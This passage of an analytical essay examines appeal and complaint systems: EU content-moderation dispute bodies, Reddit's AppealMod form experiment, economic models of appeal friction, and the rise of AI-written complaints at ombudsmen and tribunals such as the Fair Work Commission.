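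The network wants regulators to require platforms to reply to every decision and give specific reasons for any refusal. This would require little of platforms, and users would at least learn how their case ended. The network also wants platforms to implement well-reasoned decisions unless they have a compelling reason not to, which it says does not include mere disagreement. The second request comes close to making the decisions binding, which the legislature chose not to do. It would also benefit the bodies making the request, since more users would bring cases if winning had an effect.

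For now, a user who thinks a platform has not engaged in good faith can complain to their national regulator, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Digital Services Act User Support Guide*. Regulators, the European Commission, platforms and dispute bodies have been discussing common standards during 2026.

### Software and bulk filing at the Centre

The Centre promises users human review. In its published descriptions of the procedure, it mentions an online questionnaire and professional case reviewers, but no software that ranks disputes or proposes outcomes. ADR Center advertises "standardized and technologically supported workflows" for handling complaints on a large scale, but doesn't explain what the technology does.

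Software affects what the Centre's reviewers read. The Centre accepts posts in most EU languages but works in only seven. Coimisiún na Meán approved the Centre's use of machine translation for text and audio. Most of digiQ's disputes concerned posts in Slovak, which isn't one of the seven. A reviewer who relies on a translation may miss a slur or see one that isn't there. The regulator expects the Centre to check the quality of its translations regularly and to hire human translators where the software isn't good enough.

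Bulk filing already happens, though the known cases come from organisations with a stated purpose. In March 2026 the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist Instagram posts connected with a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. By the time of its report, the Centre had reviewed 20 of them and agreed with Vigilia Tech in all 20. A limit on disputes per user would have blocked these disputes as well as any junk filings.

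The ODS Network said in May 2026 that its members had seen no worrying pattern of abuse or duplicate disputes. It argues that a large number of complaints from one source isn't abuse in itself, and the Vigilia Tech cases support this. But its members earn fees from eligible disputes, so platforms will want evidence beyond the members' own account.

To limit misuse, the Centre can refuse repetitive or abusive disputes, and it requires users to declare that they haven't taken the same case to another body. It could also temporarily cap the number of disputes it accepts about a platform if it received far more than it could handle, and users would then have to go elsewhere. The €5 fee used to offer some protection too, because the Centre could keep it if a user acted in bad faith. Dropping the fee made filing easier for honest users, but it also removed a small cost for anyone filing thousands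 of disputes.

Duplicates would be harder to catch if someone sent them to several bodies at once, because each body sees only its own cases. The network therefore wants platforms to find and prove the duplicates. An automated appellant could appeal one account ban to nine bodies and falsely declare to each that it had not appealed elsewhere. If all nine accepted the case and charged ADR Center's standard fee, a platform that didn't notice the duplicates would owe €4,500 for a single ban.

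## An experiment on Reddit: questions before human review

Appeals Centre Europe has dropped its €5 fee, but requiring effort can also deter appeals. In 2022, researchers and volunteer moderators on Reddit tested a process in which banned users had to answer questions about their ban before any moderator would see the appeal. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 70% of users gave up at this point, and that moderators still granted roughly as many appeals as under the usual process. The trial ended three months before the release of ChatGPT, which can answer such questions in seconds.

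### Cheap to send, slow to judge

Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, each run by volunteers who write and enforce its rules. They can ban members permanently, but Reddit requires them to allow appeals. In 2021 they banned more than 4.9 million users. If 5% of those users appealed, the volunteers would have about 250,000 appeals to read.

A banned user gets a message giving the reason for the ban, and Reddit treats the user's first reply as the appeal, even if it is only one sentence or an insult. The moderators then look through the user's history on Reddit, ask what the user thinks went wrong, and wait for a reply. Atreja and colleagues call this imbalance "effort asymmetry". They interviewed nine moderators, who together ran over 100 subreddits, and then worked with the team at r/pics, a picture-sharing subreddit with over 29 million members. One r/pics moderator had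 already started asking some users who appealed to write at least 200 words to show that they were acting in good faith.

The moderators didn't want software to decide appeals. One worried that it would reject a user who was sincerely asking why a certain slur was forbidden. Another expected people to work out which answers an automated system would accept, which would make their answers of little use to moderators. They also wanted to keep talking to banned users directly, because these conversations sometimes showed that the moderator had made a mistake, such as missing a joke.

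### The bot and its form

This work produced AppealMod, a bot that replies to each appeal with a link to a form. It archives the appeal so that moderators don't see it until the user completes the form.

The form first asks the user to copy in the reason for the ban. It then asks three open questions: what the user did and why, what the user will do to avoid repeating it, and what the broken rule says in the user's own words. Finally, it shows five comments and asks which the subreddit should allow. The moderators had picked two. Users who send another message without completing the form get a reminder. When a user completes it, the bot moves the appeal to the top of the moderators' inbox and adds a private summary of the answers. A moderator then decides the appeal in the usual way.

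The first question is based on a three-week pilot. Of the 34 users who completed the form, 11 wrote that they didn't know why the moderators had banned them, although the ban message had told them. In four other cases, a bug in a moderation tool had left the reason out of the message. The final version sends such appeals straight to the moderators.

### Results of the trial

The trial ran in r/pics from April to August 2022 and covered only permanent bans. The bot randomly assigned each of 880 appellants to either the usual process or the form. Appellants didn't know they were in an experiment, and the moderators gave consent on the community's behalf.

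| | Usual process | Form first |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Toxic appeals sent | 58 | 57 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form took a median of just under five minutes to complete, but 311 of the 442 users never completed it, so moderators saw only 30% of that group's appeals.

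The form was even better at keeping abuse from the volunteers. Atreja and colleagues used Perspective, a program that estimates how likely people are to find a message rude or disrespectful, and counted a message as toxic if it scored 0.7 or more. By that measure, about 91% of the toxic appeals in the form group never reached a moderator. Perspective makes mistakes, such as giving high scores to users who quote their own insult to apologise for it, but these should be equally common in both groups. Stricter and looser cut-offs gave similar results.

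Moderators answered 80% of the appeals they saw from the form group and 60% of those from the group under the usual process. Atreja and colleagues count the higher rate in the system's favour, which is right for users who completed the form. But of everyone who appealed, only 24% in the form group heard back from a moderator, compared with 60% under the usual process.

The most important result is the success rate of appeals, which was 11.0% under the usual process and 9.5% with the form. A chi-squared test gave a p-value of 0.547, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time. The trial therefore found no clear evidence that the form made appeals less likely to succeed, but it was too small to rule this out. The counts give a 95% confidence interval of about 24 fewer to 11 more successful appeals among the 442 users. A loss of 24 would be about half the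 number expected to succeed under the usual process.

### The users who gave up

Nobody knows how many of the 311 users who gave up had a good case, because no moderator judged their appeals. Atreja and colleagues conclude that these users were "either insincere in their appeals or toxic in their comments". Toxicity doesn't explain most of these cases, since 259 of the 311 abandoned appeals were not toxic by their own measure. Insincerity is an inference, because the trial didn't measure it.

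The inference depends on a statistical model that Atreja and colleagues trained on 6,543 earlier appeals to r/pics, of which moderators had granted 846. The model predicts an appeal's chance of success from the text of the user's first message, written before the user saw the form. The odds that a user completed the form rose by 40% with each increase of ten percentage points in the predicted chance.

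This is good evidence that users did not give up at random. But the published coefficients also imply that about a third of users with an even chance of success would abandon their appeals. The model also gives high scores only to appeals that sound like the ones moderators granted in the past, so a user with a strong case who writes one blunt line in poor English will get a low score. Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that people whose first language isn't English may have found the form harder, but they collected no demographic data that would show who dropped out. A direct test would have taken little effort, since moderators could have judged a random sample of the abandoned appeals without knowing which group they came from.

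The form could also change who wins while leaving the total similar. Suppose 48 users in the form group would have won under the usual process. If 16 of them gave up, and 10 others won because the form let them show that they understood the rules, moderators would have granted 42 appeals instead of 48.

Another difficulty is that winning an appeal in r/pics often meant getting a second chance. Moderators told the researchers that they were more likely to lift a ban if the user apologised or explained the circumstances, and less likely if the user refused to admit a mistake. The form also includes questions about which rule the user broke and how they will behave in future, and someone who broke no rule cannot answer either honestly.

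A platform that wants to find its own mistakes should ask users what the decision got wrong. For example, *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) retells the story of Francie Latour. A man had racially abused her two young sons in a grocery shop, and when she repeated his words on Facebook to tell her friends what had happened, Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes. The r/pics form would have forced her either to apologise for something she was right to do or to argue with the question and look defiant.

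The drop-out rate would probably differ on other platforms. People banned from r/pics can still look at the pictures. Atreja and colleagues expect more users to complete such a form on services like Facebook, where people banned from a group can no longer see it. Moderators there would have more appeals to read, but fewer users with good cases would give up.

### Why effort can sort appellants

Economists have a general explanation for why a burden on appellants can improve the mix of appeals. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) starts from the fact that the losing side often knows something about whether the decision was wrong, and an appeals process uses that knowledge. Because the higher court sits only when somebody appeals, the process may reduce mistakes more cheaply than making every trial more careful. Shavell also uses this reasoning to explain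 why the law lets losing litigants start an appeal instead of leaving the higher court to pick which cases to reopen.

This works well only if people with good cases are more likely to appeal than people with bad ones. In a simple model, a person files an appeal if

*p* × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of winning, *V* is what winning is worth to that person and *c* is the cost of filing. Suppose winning is worth 100 to everyone. A wrongly banned user has a 0.7 chance of winning, so an appeal is worth 70 to her. A user who did break the rules has a 0.05 chance, so an appeal is worth 5 to him. Any cost between 5 and 70 will separate them. With 100 wronged users and 900 rule-breakers, the model gives these results:

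| Cost of filing | Appeals filed | Wronged users who win | Rule-breakers who win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 70 | 45 |
| 20 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the burden of appealing from 1 to 20 removes nine tenths of the review work without hurting any wronged users. The r/pics trial was somewhat similar. Moderators granted 11% of the appeals they saw under the usual process and 32% of those that came with a completed form, though the extra information in the answers may account for some of the increase.

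The separation is so clean because the model gives everyone the same stake and the same cost of appealing. In practice, a wronged user may value her account at only 20. With a 70% chance of success, an appeal is worth 14 to her, so she won't file if the cost is 20. A spammer who earns 1,000 from his account has only a 5% chance, but an appeal is still worth 50 to him, so he files. The cost deters anyone whose stake multiplied by their chance of success is below it, and that may include many people who did nothing wrong.

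Users' beliefs about their chance of winning also matter. A wronged user who believes that nobody reads appeals will behave like a rule-breaker who expects to lose. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* (Are, 2025) examines the barriers that activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ users met when they appealed on Instagram and TikTok, and finds that flaws in the process leave room for discrimination. If such users already expect to lose, a longer form will drive them away first. They may also face the form more often. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues cite a finding by researchers at Instagram that its software was 50% more likely to disable the accounts of Black, Indigenous and other users of colour.

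The sorting can also stop working if reviewers rely on it. Once moderators notice that people who complete the form usually deserve to win, they may start granting those appeals with little scrutiny. If this raised a rule-breaker's chance from 0.05 to 0.5, his appeal would be worth 50, which outweighs the form's burden of 20, so he would start appealing again. To keep him out, moderators have to keep judging each case on its evidence, even when most of the people who reach them deserve to win.

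### When a language model fills in the form

Atreja and colleagues chose open questions because they assumed regret was harder to fake in one's own words than by ticking a box. They also assumed that spam bots couldn't complete the form, because a person had to fill it in by hand. Neither assumption is safe now, because a language model can write a thoughtful paragraph about personal responsibility for anyone who pastes in the ban message, and an AI agent that can use a browser can fill in and submit the form.

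In the model above, this reduces the effort of filing from 20 to about 1, and all 1,000 users appeal. The result is worse if only some of them use the new tools. Suppose winning is worth 25 to everyone. For a wronged user who writes her own answers, filing still takes an effort of 20 and the appeal is worth 17.5, so she gives up. For a rule-breaker who has a language model write his, filing takes an effort of 1 and the appeal is worth 1.25, so he files. The moderators would be better off without the form, because it now screens out the wronged user but not the rule-breaker it was meant to stop.

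Real users may not respond this strongly. The trial compared the form only with the usual process, so it can't show whether people left because they had to write or because they had to follow a link and take an extra step. Someone who mainly wanted to swear at a moderator may not bother to open a chatbot first. If most of the 311 were like that, much of the reduction in workload would remain for appeals from human users, though not for those that bots file in bulk. If most of them gave up halfway through typing, the reduction probably wouldn't last. Repeating the trial now, with a third group who only had to click a button to confirm their appeal, would distinguish these explanations. Ombudsmen and tribunals already receive more complaints written with AI, so it seems unwise to assume that people will write their own appeals.

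The answers also become less useful. Moderators said the form showed them whether a user understood the rules and was willing to follow them, but a model can write answers that express both for someone who has never read the rules. The five sample comments offer little protection, because every user saw the same ones and anyone could post the solution. But moderators also considered things that a well-written answer can't change, such as the age of the account, the original reason for the ban and how the user had behaved in other subreddits since. In one case, a user's comments had received more downvotes than upvotes, and the moderator took this as a sign of trolling. This evidence can be incomplete, because Reddit lets users delete old posts. A model also wouldn't reduce friction that doesn't depend on writing, such as a deposit or a cap on filings.

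Another option is to have the reviewers do the screening. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) uses a stylised model to work out when a court should take a preliminary look before deciding whether to hear an appeal. There should be no appeal if the chance of success is below some threshold, a preliminary look if it is in a middle range, and an immediate full hearing if it is higher. A preliminary look doesn't depend on how hard the appeal was to write, so easily generated text does less damage. But the court has to pay for each look, and ten thousand generated appeals would need ten thousand of them.

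A platform that copied this design would also need to estimate each appellant's chances of winning in advance. It could use the classifier that made the first decision, but Meta's classifiers would have put the Al-Shifa appeal below the threshold.

### Do users find a better appeal process fairer?

AppealMod's designers hoped the form would also help users, since it shows them what moderators want to know. They suggest that completing it could make the process seem fairer, but they didn't ask users whether it did.

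An earlier experiment gives reason for doubt. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal at all in a large online experiment. None of the appeal designs improved people's ratings of how fair, accountable and trustworthy the automated decision was, or of how much control they felt they had. This may be because many of the written appeals went well beyond the individual decision. People objected to moderation itself, to the use of software, and to how inconsistent the whole system seemed, and a better form can't do much about these objections.

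Atreja and colleagues point out an important limitation. Participants responded to hypothetical cases and always lost, whatever they wrote. People tend to like a process less when they lose. So the experiment shows that a chance to write something doesn't make a lost case feel fair, but not how people would feel about an appeal that sometimes succeeds.

Vaccaro's doctoral dissertation, *Configuration and control in social media systems* (2020), compares this finding with one about news feeds, where control settings made users more satisfied whether or not the settings did anything. Appeals, which users said they wanted humans to review, did not make the system seem fairer. It would therefore be a mistake to judge an appeal process mainly by satisfaction surveys, because users can be pleased with a control that does nothing and may rate a useful appeal process poorly because they lost.

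In a 2021 study, Vaccaro and colleagues held nine workshops in which 33 participants from three groups (people of colour, LGBTQ+ users and artists) designed their own ways to challenge moderation. Participants wanted people like themselves to be involved, better communication from the platform, and more compassion. The sample was small and recruited from communities with bad experiences of moderation, and the workshops didn't test whether the proposals would work.

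Individual appeals can leave a systematic error uncorrected, as one case in the study shows. Facebook's software used to suspend Native Americans under the company's real-name policy because their surnames, such as Lone Hill, looked invented. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, and many others appealed too, but Facebook did not change the automated system until the community went to the press. If those users had first had to fill in a form, Facebook would have received fewer appeals and had even less reason to notice the pattern.

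### When moderators disagree with each other

The simple model also assumes that a wronged user can tell she has a good case, which is harder if the decision depends on which moderator reads the case. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million approvals and removals from five years of public logs from 24 subreddits. They report that one in seven moderation cases is disputed, meaning that at least two moderators, including bots, took opposite actions on the same comment.

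That figure is a share of actions, 13.5% of all those in the logs. A disputed comment has at least two actions by definition, so the share of comments that were disputed must be lower. The logs cover about 3.7 million comments, and the disputed actions could belong to at most 289,000 of them, or about one in thirteen. The subreddits had also volunteered to publish their logs, and most of them dealt with politics or other controversial subjects, where moderators probably disagree more than they do on other subjects.

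Many of these disputes were over removals by crude filters. In 87% of the disputed sequences a bot acted first and a human last, although the paper also reports that 46% of disputes involved any bot, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. When a bot acted first, it removed the comment 95% of the time, and human moderators usually restored it. One gaming subreddit's filter for transgender topics deleted a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren". A user whose comment is removed this way has nothing to reflect on, and a moderator could correct the error faster than the user could fill in a form, so it would make sense to check what triggered a removal before asking the user for anything.

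Trolling, where a user's intent can be hard to read, made up nearly 10% of all disputed cases, including those that began with a filter, but only 5% of undisputed ones. Harassment, hate speech and brigading (when users of one subreddit descend on another to disrupt it) were also overrepresented in disputed cases. When one human moderator reversed another, the moderator who made the reversal had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues read this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, but it could also mean that newer moderators are reluctant to overrule senior ones.

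This kind of disagreement makes friction a worse filter. Suppose inconsistent reviewing lowers a wronged user's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5 and raises a rule-breaker's from 0.05 to 0.3. If the account is worth 100 to each of them, the effort of appealing must now be equivalent to between 30 and 50 to deter only the rule-breaker, where before anything from 5 to 70 would do. A platform is unlikely to hit that range when it doesn't know what an account is worth to each user. Making reviewers more consistent would widen the range again and help everyone who appeals, including people who find forms difficult.

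Language models were poor at predicting moderators' decisions. Alipour and colleagues gave six models the subreddit's description and rules along with a comment, and asked whether to approve or remove it. They scored the answers against the moderators' last action, on a scale where guessing gets roughly 0.5 and a perfect record gets 1. The best model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, scored only 0.61 on cases that human moderators had handled without dispute and about 0.51 on cases that they had disputed among themselves. The two commercial models tested, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, were both small, and stronger ones may do better. But the last moderator's view is an unreliable standard for cases in which moderators disagree, and the models saw neither the user's history nor the rest of the conversation.

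Alipour and colleagues doubt that better models will solve this, and would send ambiguous cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones. That seems sensible for appeals too, but someone first has to recognise that a case is ambiguous. In their data, a dispute appears only after a second moderator has disagreed with the first.

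## Ombudsmen and tribunals facing AI-written complaints

The r/pics trial ended before banned users could have ChatGPT write their appeals. Many people now use a chatbot when they complain to an ombudsman, who investigates public authorities or companies, or to a tribunal, which settles legal disputes less formally than a court. Several of these bodies reported record caseloads in 2025 and 2026 and blamed AI for at least part of the increase.

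Headlines about the increase tend to merge separate effects. Chatbots send people to bodies that can't help them, more people decide to complain, and complaints get longer and cite law that doesn't exist. A body can face any one of these problems without the others, and a rule that reduces one may not reduce the rest.

### Complaints that reach the wrong body

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about the EU's own institutions. In 2025 the office handled 3,490 complaints, up 54% from 2,264 in 2024. It attributes the rise partly to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help with the EU administration.

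The suggestion is often wrong. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* records 2,249 complaints outside the office's mandate, 62% more than in 2024. Many were about national matters such as courts and healthcare. That implies about 1,390 such complaints in 2024, so their growth accounts for roughly 70% of the overall increase in complaints.

Inadmissible complaints rose by 86%, often because complainants had not first raised the problem with the institution concerned. In earlier years, staff would have told them to do so. Now the institution they name is often not responsible for the matter either, so that advice would send them to another wrong office.

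The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had an even sharper rise, from 555 complaints in 2024 to 2,725 in 2025. He linked it to AI-based tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. The growth was in complaints about companies, national authorities and international organisations, and most of these were inadmissible. (Agence Europe calls the increase almost 500%, but the two totals give 391%.)

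At the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, chatbots also steer people to the wrong procedure. A dismissed worker can claim unfair dismissal if she is eligible. She can also claim under the "general protections" rules, which forbid employers to dismiss people for certain reasons. Research for the Commission found that AI tools direct people who can't claim unfair dismissal towards general protections, according to Hall and Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims*. This adds work because the law makes the Commission settle certain jurisdictional questions before conciliation can begin, as HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* explains. The Commission had to decide about 1,400 of these questions in the two and a half years to December 2025.

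### More people filing

Until about 2023, the Fair Work Commission received a little over 30,000 applications a year, according to Dynamic Business. It received 40,190 in the year to June 2024 and 44,075 in the next. In the ten months to April 2026, it received another 44,039, according to its *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026). At that pace, the full year would bring about 53,000.

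This fits the widely quoted claim that the Commission's workload has grown by more than 70% in three years. Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, first gave the figure as a projection. By August he was describing it as an increase that had already happened, according to QLS Proctor's *FWC issues Guidance Note on AI use* (2026).

The Commission's research suggests that AI might lead more people to apply because it makes filing easier and success look more likely. According to a summary by Wolters Kluwer (2026), AI tools reduced the paperwork and emotional strain that used to make some people give up before filing, and gave applicants a procedural plan and an assessment of their prospects.

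ChatGPT's assessment of a claim may be far too optimistic. In February 2026, Hatcher told Victorian barristers about a test in which ChatGPT responded to a partly invented story of a dismissal by suggesting compensation of $15,000 to $40,000. The exercise took less than ten minutes.

Everyone who applies to the Commission waits longer because of the congestion. In a March 2026 e-mail included in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *FOI documents for release*, the Commission's general manager wrote that staff processed 57% of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90%. The Commission's members had 45% more matters on hand than a year earlier. The Commission also has to cut its budget by about 11%, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026).

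### Longer filings and invented law

The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes between consumers and financial firms, told a regulator's review that it had received rambling submissions citing nonexistent laws and ombudsman decisions (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2026). From a small sample, it estimated that AI had contributed to up to 35% of responses to its initial assessments.

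That figure isn't a share of all complaints. An initial assessment is the service's first view of a case, and people who disagree with it have the most reason to write a long reply and look for help writing it. In some types of case, heavy AI use was also associated with more entrenched positions and more requests for an ombudsman's final decision. Those requests create a second round of work even if the first assessment was right.

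The longest filings came from professional representatives. Some, who may take up to 30% of a consumer's compensation, responded to a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages that contained multiple errors.

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which handles similar disputes, received over 30,000 complaints between January and March 2026, 23% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia’s financial complaints system*. An AFCA spokesperson said that AI-generated complaints can contain irrelevant material or legal arguments that don't apply in Australia, and that working through them slows staff down. The spokesperson was not quoted as blaming AI for the increase, although the headline could easily give that impression.

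Caseload figures miss the extra work that longer complaints create. If a tribunal receives 70% more cases and each one takes 20% longer, its staff need slightly more than twice as many hours. (The 20% is invented.)

Caseload figures also count complaints rather than the people who make them. *AI-generated complaints create new headaches for insurers* (Park, 2026) describes a Korean policyholder who sent dozens of complaints about essentially the same dispute, each slightly reworded with AI. The insurer, though a private company, also had to examine and formally answer each one.

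### How much of each rise AI explains

None of these figures comes from an experiment, and the bodies differ in how much they attribute to AI:

| Body | Reported figure | What the body attributes to AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% | Part of the rise |
| Fair Work Commission | Workload up over 70% in three years | Most of the rise |
| AFCA | Over 30,000 complaints in early 2026, up 23% | Slower handling |
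| Financial Ombudsman Service | AI in up to 35% of sampled responses | Slower handling, more escalation |

The Fair Work Commission makes the strongest claim about AI's effect on case numbers. Hatcher (2026), in *Exposure draft of the Commission's Guidance Note*, reasons that the number of dismissal cases used to follow the state of the labour market but stopped doing so at about the time chatbots became popular, and that AI-generated language now appears widely in applications. In his February speech, quoted in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, he said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI was the principal cause of the change.

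The inference is reasonable, but someone who used AI to write her application might have applied anyway. The growth in applications also only loosely matches the spread of chatbots. The largest jump, of up to 10,000 applications, came in the year to June 2024, when chatbots were newer and presumably less widely used. Growth then slowed to about 4,000 before picking up again.

In the Commission's own survey, about 40% of applicants said they had used generative AI. At that rate, if applications rose from 100 to 170, about 68 of the 170 applicants would have used AI. AI could explain nearly all of the 70 extra applications only if almost none of those 68 people would have applied without it, which is hard to believe.

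But Hatcher claims only that AI is the main cause, which would be true if AI had brought in a little over 35 of the 68, or about half. Members of the Commission thought AI had played a part in 50% to 75% of recent cases. If they are right, AI would need to have brought in an even smaller share of its users. His claim is therefore plausible, but the survey can't confirm it because it recorded what applicants did, not what they would have done without a chatbot. It also covered only dismissal and general protections cases, while the 70% covers the whole workload.

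The European Ombudsman's explanation is more cautious, and the surge in misdirected complaints supports it, because inaccurate advice from chatbots would produce such a surge. But in 2025 the office also ran publicity campaigns for its 30th anniversary and received several mass complaints outside its mandate, including some about the Middle East and Romania's annulled presidential election. It could measure the role of chatbots fairly easily by asking on the complaint form how people had heard of it.

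### Who benefits, and whether they win

Some of the new complainants have good cases that they could not have presented before. In *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026), the Financial Ombudsman Service's chief operating officer, writes that AI can help people overcome language and literacy barriers. He adds that it can make a significant difference to whether people with neurodevelopmental conditions and some vulnerable consumers can use the service. A clear complaint also saves the investigator time.

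The European Ombudsman opened 492 inquiries in 2025, up from 415, an increase it attributes to greater public awareness of its work. There was one extra inquiry for every 16 extra complaints. The office also transferred the complaint or advised the complainant where else to turn in 2,008 cases, so some people whom a chatbot misdirected may still have reached the right body.

Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether AI-assisted complaints succeed more or less often than others. McNamara's *What does the FWC’s new AI guidance mean?* (2026) reports that a worker who represented himself won at the Fair Work Commission after using AI to build his case. Another worker relied on AI for a claim against the supermarket chain Aldi that had no reasonable prospect of success, and the Commission ordered him to pay $1,230 towards Aldi's costs, according to Hall and Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant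 makes an AI-generated claim* (2026). In New Zealand, a tenant used AI to claim $40,000 over problems that included unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer, and the tribunal awarded $80, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*.

Even good statistics would be easy to misread. Suppose 100 people complain without AI and 40 of them win. With AI, the same 100 people explain themselves better and 45 win. Another 70 people also complain, and 10 of them win. The success rate drops from 40% to 32%, so a tribunal that looked only at the rate would conclude that AI had made complaints worse, even though 15 more people had obtained a remedy.

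From 20 October 2026, the Commission's forms for individual disputes ask about AI use, so it could compare the outcomes of applicants who disclose using AI with those of other applicants. It would have to analyse applicants with lawyers separately from those without, since some may use a chatbot because they have no lawyer.

### Disclosure rules

The questions on the form are part of a new guidance note. The Fair Work Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026) requires people to tell the Commission when and how they used generative AI, and to check that the document is correct and relevant. A witness statement must also reflect the witness's own words and knowledge.

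Disclosure takes an honest applicant a minute or two, and the Commission promises to judge documents on their merits if applicants follow the rules. It is much harder for her to verify that every case she cites exists and supports her argument, which she must do without using another AI tool. Finding out whether a case exists is manageable, but judging whether it supports an argument takes some legal skill, and many people turned to a chatbot because they lacked that skill.

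An applicant who doesn't care about accuracy can tick the box without checking, so the checking rule burdens conscientious people most. But it does give the Commission grounds to act against applicants who haven't checked, by giving a document less weight, disregarding it, ordering costs or dismissing the case.

The Commission has softened the rule for people without lawyers, so only professional representatives have to link to every case they cite. In March, Hatcher asked for comments on whether to extend the requirement to everyone, but noted that people representing themselves might struggle to add links. Treating professionals more strictly makes sense, especially after the 200-page filings in London, because someone who charges for a submission can be expected to read it.

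The rule on witness statements is harder on people who use AI because they struggle to express themselves. But the Commission has a good reason for the rule, because it needs to know what the witness remembers, and a chatbot can easily add a plausible detail.

These rules may reduce invented law, but they do little to limit the number of applications. Hall and Wilcox point out that AI has the most influence before anyone files, while people are deciding whether to claim.

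### Plain words, page limits and web forms

Other bodies rely on advice. Ireland's Office of the Ombudsman, which handles complaints about public services, tells people in its *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence* that cases with AI-generated material generally take longer. It says they can best help by answering the questions on its web form in their own words. Following this advice is little burden on an honest complainant as long as it remains optional. If staff started rejecting text that sounded artificial, people who can't write well would lose the help they had just gained from AI.

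Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) gives public agencies more forgiving advice. If staff can understand the problem, it doesn't matter whether the complainant used AI. If not, staff should phone or write to ask the complainant to explain it in their own words. The ombudsman also suggests giving people a ready-made prompt that asks a chatbot for a short, simple complaint in the user's own voice, so they can keep using AI and the agency gets a complaint it can read.

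The same guidelines list signs of AI writing, including very formal language, a rigid structure and long sentences. A retired civil servant, or someone who learned English from textbooks, might write like that without AI. A wrong guess does little harm here because staff only ask for clarification, but it would do much more at a body that gave AI-written complaints less weight.

A page limit would be the most direct way to deal with a 200-page reply to a six-page decision. But a chatbot can shorten a text in seconds, while someone who writes her own complaint has to decide what to leave out without knowing what the investigator will find important. A limit for everyone could burden people who don't use AI more than those who do. Limiting only paid representatives would avoid this, and a short set of questions gives everyone else some guidance about what matters.

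In October 2025 the European Ombudsman stopped registering complaints that arrive by e-mail. Staff now reply with a standard message that explains what the office can investigate and directs the sender to an online form. The share of complaints outside the mandate fell from about 67% in the first ten months of the year to 47% in the last two. Part of this fall is due to a change in counting, because misdirected e-mails no longer enter the statistics.

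As with the form on r/pics, some people with good cases may also have given up. The annual totals imply that the office recorded about 100 complaints a month within its mandate before the change and about 120 afterwards. It doesn't seem to have lost many of these complaints, though rounding makes the second number uncertain and complaints were rising anyway. People who wrote to the wrong body may have been hurt more by the change, because staff used to advise them where to go instead, and those who write by e-mail may now get only the standard message.

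### Early contact and informal settlement

The Fair Work Commission is also piloting a way to resolve general protections disputes early. Senior staff try to contact both sides within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response. They explain what the procedure covers and try to settle the dispute informally, holding a conference only if they need one.

The Commission says early results show many cases ending quickly, but it gave no numbers in its May statement. The pilot seems well suited to the misdirection problem, since a person can tell applicants within two weeks that a chatbot has sent them to the wrong procedure. It also requires almost nothing of honest applicants. For someone who struggles with writing, a phone call may work far better than a form.

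When claims settle quickly, an employer may pay a small sum to get rid of a hopeless one, and if word spreads that filing brings in money, more people will file. An applicant with a strong claim and no adviser may also accept too little. The Commission could watch for both problems by recording settlement amounts and asking experienced staff to assess a random sample of the settled cases.

Some applicants seem to consult a chatbot even during spoken conciliation sessions. In the Commission's research, conciliators described applicants who came back from a break with noticeably more professional language and positions that contradicted what they had said before.

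### The bodies' own use of AI

These bodies use AI themselves, but mostly not for decisions that affect complainants. The European Ombudsman is testing a language-model system that the European Commission built for EU institutions. Staff can use it to summarise long documents, research legislation and improve drafts, but must check everything it produces. They may not use it to decide cases, judge admissibility or choose which complaints to handle first.

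The office has thus ruled out the use that would probably save it the most time, since nearly two thirds of the complaints it received in 2025 fell outside its mandate. The restriction protects people whose complaints look misdirected but aren't. The web form already does some of the sorting by asking everyone the same questions.

The Financial Ombudsman Service also promises that people will continue to make its decisions. Complaints go to financial firms first, and the service warns that rigid software for sorting them may filter out complex cases or unusual kinds of vulnerability. It wants the regulator to ask firms for evidence that their automated triage identifies vulnerable customers.

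The Fair Work Commission's planned tools are for work other than the dismissal cases that cause most concern. One will help staff check enterprise agreements (collective deals on pay and conditions) before a Commission member decides whether to approve them. The Commission is also considering an AI voice agent for its helpline, which gets many calls about matters outside the Commission's remit. Accurate answers from the agent could correct some of the bad advice callers had received from other chatbots, but callers would also have good reason to believe any wrong answers, because they would come from the tribunal's own helpline.

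### What platforms could copy

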